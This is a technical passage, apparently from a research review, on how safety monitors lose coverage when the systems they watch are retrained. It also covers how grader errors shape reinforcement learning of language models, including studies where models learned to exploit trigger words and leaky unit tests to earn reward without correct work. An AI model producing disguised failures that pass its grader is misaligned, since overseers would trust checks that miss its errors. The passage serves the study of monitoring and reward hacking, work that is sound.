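In default traffic without the monitor, C1 crashed almost once per kilometre and C5 crashed 0.29 times per kilometre. Coverage fell from 76% to 57% over the same training. With the monitor on, the crash rate still fell, from 0.228 per kilometre to 0.125. But C2 crashed slightly less often than C5 with the monitor, although it crashed much more often without it.

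| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still held for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

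The fall in coverage is too large to be chance. Each figure in the table comes from 600 trips, and if most of those trips ended in a crash, the standard error of each coverage figure is about two percentage points. The differences in the last column are less certain. The 4% difference in default traffic is well within sampling error, and even the 18% difference could be partly chance, though all four are in the same direction.

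Coverage did not fall at every step of training. With twice as many vehicles, C2 crashed less than C1, and the monitor's coverage rose from 71% to 75%. In default traffic, C3 drove worse than C2, and coverage also fell. So we cannot tell from a controller's improvement alone whether coverage rose or fell.

The car was also far more dangerous than any real one, which let the researchers count many crashes but means their numbers cannot predict those of a real vehicle. They sampled a single training run, and in their set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. One example is enough to defeat a safety argument that assumes constant coverage, but it cannot establish that retraining usually lowers coverage, or how large the loss would be for an AI agent watched by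 a classifier.

Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported an earlier version of the experiment in a workshop presentation with the same title, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Coverage was almost the same for C5 (74%) as for C1 (75%), with a peak of 82% at C2. They still concluded that training the controller brought the monitor closer to random guessing, because its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, fell from 0.68 to 0.28. Nearly all of that fall came from false alarms. The share of alerts that were genuine dropped from 63% to 10%, because the monitor raised false alarms twice as often and because a safer driver travels further between crashes, which leaves more time for false alarms. The evidence for a large fall in coverage comes only from the later experiment, which used four times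 as many trips.

### How a fixed monitor loses coverage

A monitor catches some types of failure more reliably than others. Its overall coverage is an average, weighted by how often the system produces each type:

coverage = Σ (share of failures that are of type i) × (chance that the monitor catches type i)

Retraining the system changes the shares, so coverage can change even if every chance in the second bracket stays the same. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) worked out the general theory for any system paired with a checker. They conclude that coverage is a property of the pair, and that changing the system can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. The product bound for reactor protection avoids this problem because it relies on the chance that the monitor is perfect, not on the monitor's coverage.

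Suppose a monitor stops every collision with an obstacle straight ahead and none with an obstacle at the side. A controller causes 100 hazards a month, 90 ahead and 10 at the side, so the car has ten accidents a month. After retraining, the controller causes only 30 hazards a month, but the car could have anywhere from no accidents, if all 30 hazards are ahead, to 30, if all are at the side.

| Controller | Hazards ahead (caught) | Hazards at the side (missed) | Coverage | Accidents |
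|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Retrained, version A | 20 | 10 | 67% | 10 |
| Retrained, version B | 15 | 15 | 50% | 15 |
| Retrained, version C | 28 | 2 | 93% | 2 |

Version A has learned to avoid only hazards that the monitor would have caught, so coverage falls while the number of accidents stays the same. Version B also has five new hazards at the side, perhaps because it now swerves round obstacles that it used to drive into, and accidents rise by half. Version C has eliminated a larger share of its side hazards than of its hazards ahead, so the controller and the coverage both improve.

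Accidents rise only in version B, which has new hazards that the monitor misses. Popov and Strigini point out that an improvement is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces none. A developer who retrains a neural network can seldom show that the retraining meets this condition.

The formula for the residual failure rate also shows how far coverage can fall before accidents increase. In the example, hazards fell to 30% of their former number, so the missed share could grow from 10% to 33% before accidents increased. The higher the initial coverage, the less it can fall. If a monitor misses 1% of hazards and retraining halves the hazards, accidents will increase once coverage drops below 98%. If the monitor initially misses half of the hazards, the same retraining means accidents cannot increase, even if the monitor then catches nothing.

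### The same effect in a robot arm

Terrosi and colleagues did not sort the crashes by type, so they inferred the mechanism from the coverage figures. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could observe it more directly in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. In their simulation, a robot arm places a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judges from a picture whether the arm succeeded. One common failure is a hover, in which the arm is still holding the cube above the floor of the tray. From a low camera, the gap under the cube is visible if the cube is above the tray's rim, but the rim can hide the gap if the cube is lower. In a separate test, the model missed none of 160 high hovers and 148 of 160 low ones.

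The arm trained only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and the judge had no part in this. The success rate rose from 67% to 97%. Guan and colleagues counted the hovers in 10,000 attempts without training and in 10,000 made over five rounds of training.

| Position of the cube | Hovers, untrained | Missed | Hovers, in training | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the rim | 1,093 | 66 | 84 | 4 |
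| Below the rim | 499 | 431 | 91 | 82 |
| All | 1,592 | 497 | 175 | 86 |

Training removed 92% of the high hovers but only 82% of the low ones. The judge still caught each type about as well as before, but low hovers, which it caught less often, now made up a larger share of the total. Its coverage of all hovers therefore fell from 69% to 51%, a change Guan and colleagues call *coverage shift*. The result was still much safer, because the number of missed hovers fell from 497 to 86. Only 175 hovers remained after training, so even a judge that caught none of them would have missed fewer than before.

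They also retrained the arm on all its attempts, including the failures. The success rate did not improve, but coverage still fell to 59%. Part of the loss therefore came from the way their procedure re-estimates the arm's settings rather than from learning the task. Even if a round of training barely changes performance, a developer cannot assume that coverage has held.

Coverage fell as a side effect of training. Neither the car nor the arm was trained against its monitor or rewarded for hiding failures. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further, as can happen when a reward depends on passing the monitor.

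Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from language models in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then used the same models as judges. The stronger the model that wrote a wrong answer, the less likely a given judge was to catch the error. The judges therefore helped weak models more. In one case, filtering answers through the same judge closed 76% of the accuracy gap between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after training, so it supports the general pattern but does not measure the effect of retraining.

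### Measuring coverage after each change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the system and its monitor together after every change to the system. Rerunning an unchanged monitor on the same stored failures is no substitute, because the result will be the same however much the system has changed. A stored set can also be misleading from the start. The first failures that Guan and colleagues prepared for this camera included only hovers above the rim. The judge caught every failure in that set but missed nearly a third of the hovers that the untrained arm produced.

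The same doubt applies to planted failures. Popov and Strigini accept them when there is an independent reason to expect them to resemble real ones. For example, engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to a stronger dose of the same mix of radiation, which should produce the same faults more often. Popov and Strigini found no comparable argument for design errors in software.

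Failures that an AI agent commits avoid this doubt, but they become harder to collect as the agent improves. In the earlier budget, the developer needed 59 known failures to prove 95% coverage. An agent that only just met its own limit would take about 1.1 billion actions to commit 59 failures, as many as the developer would need to test the agent without counting the monitor. Known failures therefore save trials only if the developer can collect them in fewer trials than the agent would take to commit them.

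Popov and Strigini also warn against averaging a monitor's coverage by driving time. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of a car's hazards by day and 50% at night, and that the car does half its driving at night. Averaging by driving time gives a coverage of 70%. But if nine out of ten hazards occur at night, the monitor catches only 54% of all hazards. The average has to be weighted by the share of hazards that occur in each condition, and those shares may change with each new controller.

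Coverage alone is also a poor summary of a change, since it fell in the robot-arm experiment while the number of missed failures dropped by more than 80%. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of failures missed and the number missed per attempt. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for the monitored system: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains compared with an ideal system, and how much the monitor reduces availability. In the car experiment with twice as many vehicles, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.31 with C5. The remaining crashes rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre, and false alarms hardly changed. The controller's own crash rate fell by a quarter, so an engineer who looked only at that would have approved the update.

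## Graders that err at random in reinforcement learning

Language models often learn from a grader's verdicts, unlike the simulated car and the robot arm. In the simplest case, the grader's misses and false alarms are both random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which such errors slow training but do not reverse it, unless the grader flags good answers more often than bad ones. The delay matters little if a safety property allows a failure rate of 1%, but a great deal if it allows only one failure in a million.

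### How group-relative reward works

The theory describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training models on tasks that a program can grade. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the grader flags it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
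4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

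### When the share of bad answers falls

Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a question, c the grader's coverage and a its false-alarm rate. The derivation also has four steps:

1. A good answer earns 1 − a on average and a bad one earns 1 − c. The difference is J = c − a, coverage minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's index.
2. Dividing by the standard deviation σ turns this into a difference in advantage of J/σ. A share q = 1 − a − Jp of all answers pass, so σ = √(q(1 − q)).
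3. The model's tendency to answer badly depends on an internal number z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each answer changes z in proportion to its advantage, multiplied by 1 − p if the answer is bad and by −p if it is good. Averaged over both kinds, and with a learning rate of η, z changes by −η(J/σ)p(1 − p) per step.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

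Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. If J is zero, the grader flags good and bad answers equally often, and p changes only at random because each group is a small random sample.

The theory sets no fixed minimum for coverage, the share of bad answers a grader catches. A grader that catches only 10% of bad answers still improves the model if it flags only 5% of good ones. Claude Code's classifier, with 83% coverage and few false alarms, would have a J (coverage minus the false-alarm rate) of about 0.83, although its misses were not random.

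The equation also shows that p changes slowly when either good or bad answers are rare, because learning depends on comparing the two. A model that never gives a good answer to a question can't start to learn from that question.

Most questions allow several kinds of good and bad answer. Rad and colleagues found that the good kind that starts out most common eventually displaces the other good kinds, while the bad kinds become equally common. More bad kinds slow the decline in p, but random misses don't favour any one of them.

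### How long a very low failure rate takes

Once p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1 and σ settles at √(a(1 − a)), which is 0.218 with 5% false alarms. The equation then has a simple solution:

p ≈ σ ÷ (J × ηt)

where t is the number of training steps. At 90% coverage, J is 0.85 and p is about 0.256/(ηt). At 50% coverage, J is 0.45 and p is about 0.484/(ηt). The grader with lower coverage needs almost twice as much training to reach the same failure rate, but it gets there.

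With either grader, each tenfold reduction in p, the share of bad answers, takes ten times as much training. At 90% coverage, p falls from 50% to 1% when ηt reaches 35. It falls to one in a million only when ηt reaches 256,000, which is about 7,000 times as much training. Reaching the limit of 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ from the earlier agent budget would require an ηt of about 95 million.

A grader that misses failures at random may be good enough for a safety property that limits only the average failure rate. Since p falls as 1/t, the total number of failures grows with the logarithm of t, much more slowly than the √T in Christiano's low-stakes goal. His argument needed a perfect objective, but under this theory a grader with random misses would also be sufficient.

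The table gives the training needed, in units of ηt, for a model that starts with half its answers bad. The last column applies the same equation to groups of eight.

| Coverage | False alarms | To reach 1% bad answers | To reach one in a million | One in a million, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 2,000 | 380,000 |
| 90% | 0% | 21 | 2,100 | 420,000 |
| 50% | 0% | 29 | 2,800 | 760,000 |
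| 90% | 5% | 35 | 256,000 | 480,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 61 | 484,000 | 900,000 |

In the theory, which assumes very large groups, false alarms delay the last stage far more than misses do. Without false alarms, almost every answer passes once the model is good, so the standard deviation becomes tiny. Dividing by it gives the rare flagged answer a large negative advantage, about −1,000 for a perfect grader when p is one in a million. In a group of eight, however, a single flagged answer has an advantage of only −2.6. At that group size, training requires an ηt of about 380,000 even with a perfect grader, because the model hardly ever produces the bad answers it must learn from.

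Blocking flagged answers after training reduces the amount of training needed to reach a given failure rate. If the grader's errors are still random, 90% coverage cuts the failures that get through by a factor of ten, which would otherwise take ten times as much training. With large groups and 5% false alarms, the residual failure rate would then reach one in a million at an ηt of 25,600 instead of 256,000. At 50% coverage, blocking only halves the required ηt, from 484,000 to 242,000.

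A KL penalty can stop the decline in p, which settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. Coverage then affects the final failure rate as well as the speed of the decline. Suppose the reference model gives bad answers half the time, false alarms are at 5%, and the penalty's strength β is a hundredth of η. In Rad and colleagues' equation for this case, p settles at about 1.2% with 90% coverage and 2.1% with 50%. For p to settle at one in a million with 90% coverage, β would have to be about 3.5 million times smaller than η.

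### Testing the threshold on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They graded every attempt with unit tests, then changed the verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They used no KL penalty and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first attempt.

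| J | Coverage | False alarms | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 40% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved in every setting with J above zero, barely changed at zero and almost stopped solving problems at −0.1. The equation predicted the direction of each result, but the collapse was much faster than expected. At J = −0.1, the reward's effect is at most about a tenth as strong as in training with a perfect grader, which added eight percentage points. The equation therefore predicts a loss of less than one point, but the model lost more than twelve. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers. The training software cuts these off and gives them no reward, which adds false alarms and lowers J further.

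The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that misses do more damage than false alarms. They link this to the long-run decline, but the theory favours the grader *without* false alarms in the long run. The σ in the equation explains the result better. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the grader with no misses makes p fall more than twice as fast as the one with no false alarms. Their speeds are equal when p is 50%, and below that the grader with no false alarms is faster. The ranking from this experiment may therefore not apply when a developer is trying to remove the last few failures.

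The experiment was also too short to test the long-run decline, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on the final accuracy. If all the problems were equally hard, the gain with the perfect grader would correspond to an ηt of about 1.6. At that rate, reaching an ηt of 256,000 would take more than 200 million steps.

### Why a grader with J = 0 still scored 0.781

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They scored it by the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems, counting an answer without a code block as −0.25. Before training, it scored 0.487.

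In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues randomly selected groups of 16 answers and reversed all the test results in those groups. The average score late in training was 0.890 with no reversals, 0.884 with 20%, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. With 50%, it was 0.355, below the untrained model's score, though the four runs differed widely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 20% and no reversals runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

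Reversing a whole group is also a relatively mild error, because the other groups keep the correct order and it prevails on average. Errors that affect single answers scramble the order within a group. Reversing 10% of single answers, rather than 10% of groups, lowered the best score from 0.891 to 0.864.

A second experiment varied misses and false alarms separately. The table gives the best score that each run reached.

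| False alarms | 5% misses | 15% misses | 30% misses | 40% misses | 50% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

In the bottom right cell, coverage and the false alarm rate are both 50%, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing about correctness. Yet the score rose from 0.487 to 0.781.

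The errors in this grid came from two random draws for each group. One decided whether to turn every pass into a failure, and the other decided whether to turn every failure into a pass. When both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of the groups keep their true results and a quarter have them reversed, so these two quarters cancel each other out on average. In the remaining half, all the tested answers receive the same reward.

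But the researchers never altered the penalty for answers without a code block. Even when all the tested answers in a group receive the same reward, an answer without code receives a lower one, so the model still learns to produce code. The untrained model often ran out of space before it finished an answer, so learning to finish could raise its score considerably with no improvement in programming. Plesner and colleagues lack the records to measure how much of the gain came from this.

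The figure of 0.781 is also an average of peak scores, taken from two records with the same random seed. A peak makes a model whose score fluctuates look better than it usually is. In the main experiment, the runs with 50% reversals had an average peak of 0.599 but a later average of 0.355. The grid's method reverses a quarter of the groups rather than half, so its training signal varies less. This may help to explain the higher peak, but one seed is not enough to tell.

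The grid also can't show whether misses or false alarms are worse. Without the code penalty, swapping their rates leaves the distribution of advantages exactly the same, and adding the penalty barely changes this. Cells with swapped rates still differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives an idea of how much of the variation in the grid is due to chance.

### Where random errors did lasting damage

Some models have collapsed although J was well above zero. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30%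 reversed, although its grader had a J of 0.4, twice that of the Qwen model's grader.

The equation accounts for what a model learned before this training only through the starting value of p. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful from such rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably. One possible reason is chance. If good answers are rare, the push from the reward is weak, and a few unlucky groups may eliminate good answers before the model has learned to repeat them. Rad and colleagues include such fluctuations in their theory, but the rule based on J describes only the average course of training.

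In another study in the survey, El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent reversals lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and Gupta and Joshi point out that longer training under such a penalty may not recover the lost points. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the model, and restoring it recovered about six points.

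Training on faulty rewards can also hurt a model's performance on other tasks. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, also in the survey, such training lowered a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test of general science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the reward errors depended on the format of the answer, so random errors may not have caused the whole drop.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the answer keys for mathematics problems with random whole numbers. The trained model performed 6.7% to 27.8% worse than before training. With such keys, good and bad answers both nearly always fail, so J is close to zero and the theory predicts no systematic change. But the grader accepts the same wrong number every time a question returns, so although the researchers chose that number at random, the error is tied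 to a particular answer. Zhu and Kang object to experiments with random reversals because real graders usually apply fixed rules and repeat their mistakes.

The theory can apply to error rates that change during training, but Rad and colleagues tested only fixed ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader whose coverage fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. If its false-alarm rate were 20% throughout, J would drop from 0.48 to −0.03, and a measurement at the start of training would not reveal the drop. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

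Developers cannot infer from a rising test score that J is positive. The survey describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, and by 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, with some suspecting that clipping strengthened habits the Qwen model already had and others suspecting that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend a comparison run with random rewards to measure how much of a gain comes from the grader's verdicts.

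## Graders whose errors a model can learn to exploit

A grader that catches 90% of failures may miss a random tenth of them, or it may catch most kinds of failure and always miss one kind. Both graders have the same average coverage before training, but the model can learn to exploit only the second grader's errors, by producing the kind of failure it always misses.

### How coverage can fall from 90% to zero

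Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are good, 9% are visible failures, which the grader always flags, and 1% are disguised failures, which it always passes. Training then removes the visible failures and leaves 90 good answers for every disguised failure, so disguised failures make up 1 in 91 answers, or about 1.1%. The grader's coverage, the share of failures it flags, has fallen from 90% to zero.

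Training cut the model's failure rate from 10% to 1.1%. But the developer could have achieved the same rate without training by blocking every flagged answer, because disguised failures would also make up 1.1% of the answers that got through. Blocking flagged answers after training would not lower the rate further. A developer who still believed in 90% coverage would expect a residual failure rate of 0.11%, a tenth of the true rate, and would see no flags to suggest otherwise.

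Good answers and disguised failures stay in proportion under one of the training rules that Rad and colleagues analyse, in which a KL penalty holds each update close to the current model. The rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × reward)

where η is the step size. Two behaviours with the same reward grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If disguised failures earn more than good work by an average margin d, their odds against good work grow exponentially:

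odds after n updates = starting odds × e^(η × d × n)

A grader that only passes or fails answers can create such a margin through false alarms. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of good answers but passes every disguised failure. Good answers then score 0.95 on average and disguised failures score 1, so d is 0.05. If η is 0.2, the odds grow by about 1% per update.

| Updates | Good answers | Visible failures | Disguised failures | Coverage | Average reward |
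|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.865 |
| 26 | 98.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5% | 0.950 |
| 200 | 92.4% | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 0.954 |
| 450 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.975 |
| 900 | 1.1% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 0.999 |

The failure rate falls from 10% to 1.5% in the first 26 updates, then climbs to nearly 99%, while the average reward rises throughout. The failure rate starts to climb when J, which is coverage minus the false-alarm rate, drops from its initial 0.85 to below zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls when the grader is fixed and imperfect.

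In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the most common kind of good answer displaces the others when there is no KL penalty, because the model samples and reinforces it more often. Their result concerns correct answers, but the training algorithm treats a disguised failure that always passes the same way. If all the good answers in the example are of one kind, that kind should displace the disguised failure. If they are spread over 180 kinds, at 0.5% each, the disguised failure should displace them, because at 1% it is the most common accepted behaviour. The risk is therefore greater on questions for which the model has no reliable method. In this theory, a disguised failure that the model never produces at the start can't appear later.

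### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of grader error affect training. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add three to six long decimal numbers. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they could corrupt the grader's verdicts by a known rule and still measure true accuracy. In some runs the errors were random. In others, the grader passed any answer that contained a certain word, or any answer close to the correct one. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four attempts per question, and they then tested the models on 500 new sums.

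| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Misses a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Flags a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

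The Qwen model scored 3.4 points lower when trained with a grader that randomly missed half of all wrong answers than when trained with a perfect grader. With the "python" grader, it scored 85 points lower and ended up far worse than before training. Egashira and colleagues point out that this collapse can happen even if the grader's miss rate starts very low.

The two words did different damage because the models used them differently. With "Certainly", the model put the word first and then worked through the sum mostly as before. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy stopped improving at a moderate level. With "python", the model began to write program code and give an arbitrary number as the code's output. This passed every time, whereas the untrained model's honest attempts were correct only about one time in five. Training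 therefore reinforced the fake code, and the model lost its ability to add.

In the earlier example, disguised failures scored slightly higher than good work. Here they should be compared with an honest *attempt*, because a model can choose an approach that always passes but can't simply choose to give a correct answer. Honest attempts often fail, so the margin is much larger.

#### Which triggers do harm

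To find out what determines the damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo3-7B with about 60 three-word phrases, one training run for each. They first collected 10,240 answers from the untrained model and measured each phrase's frequency, the share of answers that contained it. They also measured its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers with the phrase would receive from a perfect grader. This is positive if those answers are better than the model's average and negative if they are worse.

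| Phrase that the grader always passed | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because the model learned them along with correct work. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones usually faded before doing harm. The first two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but the second was twice as common, and the model trained on it kept repeating its instructions and never answered.

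Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product is not a formula for the damage. In the table, the product is about −0.008 for the harmless phrase, −0.017 for the phrase that caused collapse and +0.03 for the worse of the two plateaus. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors separately and do not claim that the product predicts the score.

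The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the grader passed answers with "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect grader. At 80%, training slowed considerably, and the Qwen model got worse before partly recovering. A simple explanation for the 50% result is that fake code earned about 0.5 on average, so honest work earned more once the model got over half the sums right. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on a perfect grader's verdicts, so it stays the same however often the faulty grader passes the trigger.

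A narrower error can also be worse than a broad one. In one comparison, one grader accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one, and another accepted only those on one side. The second grader missed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, particularly OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who chose by initial miss rate would have picked the more harmful grader.

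The same grader error can affect models differently. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" in training, so the most destructive trigger had no effect. But it collapsed with most of the graders that accepted approximate answers, perhaps because it could already produce such answers easily.

False alarms that follow a rule were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid them and still do the task. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

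#### What occasional correct grading can repair

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect grader for some of the training steps. When the trigger would otherwise have caused a plateau, using the perfect grader on one step in ten restored most of the progress. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Its accuracy was high, but the faulty grader's coverage was still close to zero. If the model later made mistakes, that grader would pass nearly all of them, so a developer could not go back to relying on it as a monitor.

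The results were consistent across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, apart from one plateau that later turned into a slight decline. They also held for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But the task was always arithmetic, and the researchers had planted the errors. Real graders may have several faults at once, and a model has to come across them before it can exploit them.

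### Programming tests with real gaps

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied grader errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, checks each program with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the original tests and another on the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

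Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the measure and the standard of success for the main comparison. The original tests would count as harmless if the model trained on them finished less than 1.5 percentage points behind the other model on 292 held-out tasks, with 95% confidence, and if the share of its rewards that went to misses did not rise. The extra tests scored both models on those tasks.

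The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other model but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. The higher reward came from an easier grader, not better programming. A developer who compared only training rewards would have chosen the model that did slightly worse on the held-out tasks.

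#### Counting the misses

Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were suspected misses by the original grader. They received about 15% of the rewards, and that share did not rise significantly from the first quarter of training to the last.

But the extra tests were imperfect too. Zhang classified all 2,821 suspected misses from the main experiment and found that only 48% were wrong programs (95% interval: 36% to 61%). In other cases, an extra test rejected correct code or used an input that the task did not allow, or the program hit a time limit. Under an earlier version of the classification rules, the share was 69%. A developer who uses a stricter grader to measure coverage may therefore blame the first grader for errors made by the second.

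Zhang could largely predict where the misses would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the audit measured how many of the programs passed the original tests. It then recorded the share of these that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of misses among the rewarded programs in training. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, suspected misses made up 46% of the rewarded programs, compared with 2% on the rest.

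The misses were also concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. For some of those 18, the extra tests were at fault, so a repair would have to check both sets. The amount of faulty reward a repair removes may also be a poor guide to how much the model improves. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

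#### Why the wrong programs did not spread

The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On 9 of the 11 tasks with persistent misses that Zhang examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'. Training had therefore selected existing errors rather than teaching the model new ones. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the wrong one. This resembles the first version of the 90-9-1 example, in which disguised failures stay in proportion to good work.

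In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, however, every passing program was a suspected miss. All the positive advantage then went to suspected misses, so the model could have learned from them. Zhang looked for growth over a longer period by training two other small models for 800 steps and again found none. The test was sensitive enough for one of the models, but for the other it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

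One likely reason the results differ from the arithmetic experiments is that a trigger word worked on every question, whereas a gap in one task's tests helped only on that task. On the task with the most persistent misses, all 55 wrong programs were different. In a direct test, *Wrong the Same Way* found that models exploited an error more when it worked on more questions, and that this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. In ordinary training, all questions update the same weights, so a trick the model learns on one question becomes more likely on the others.

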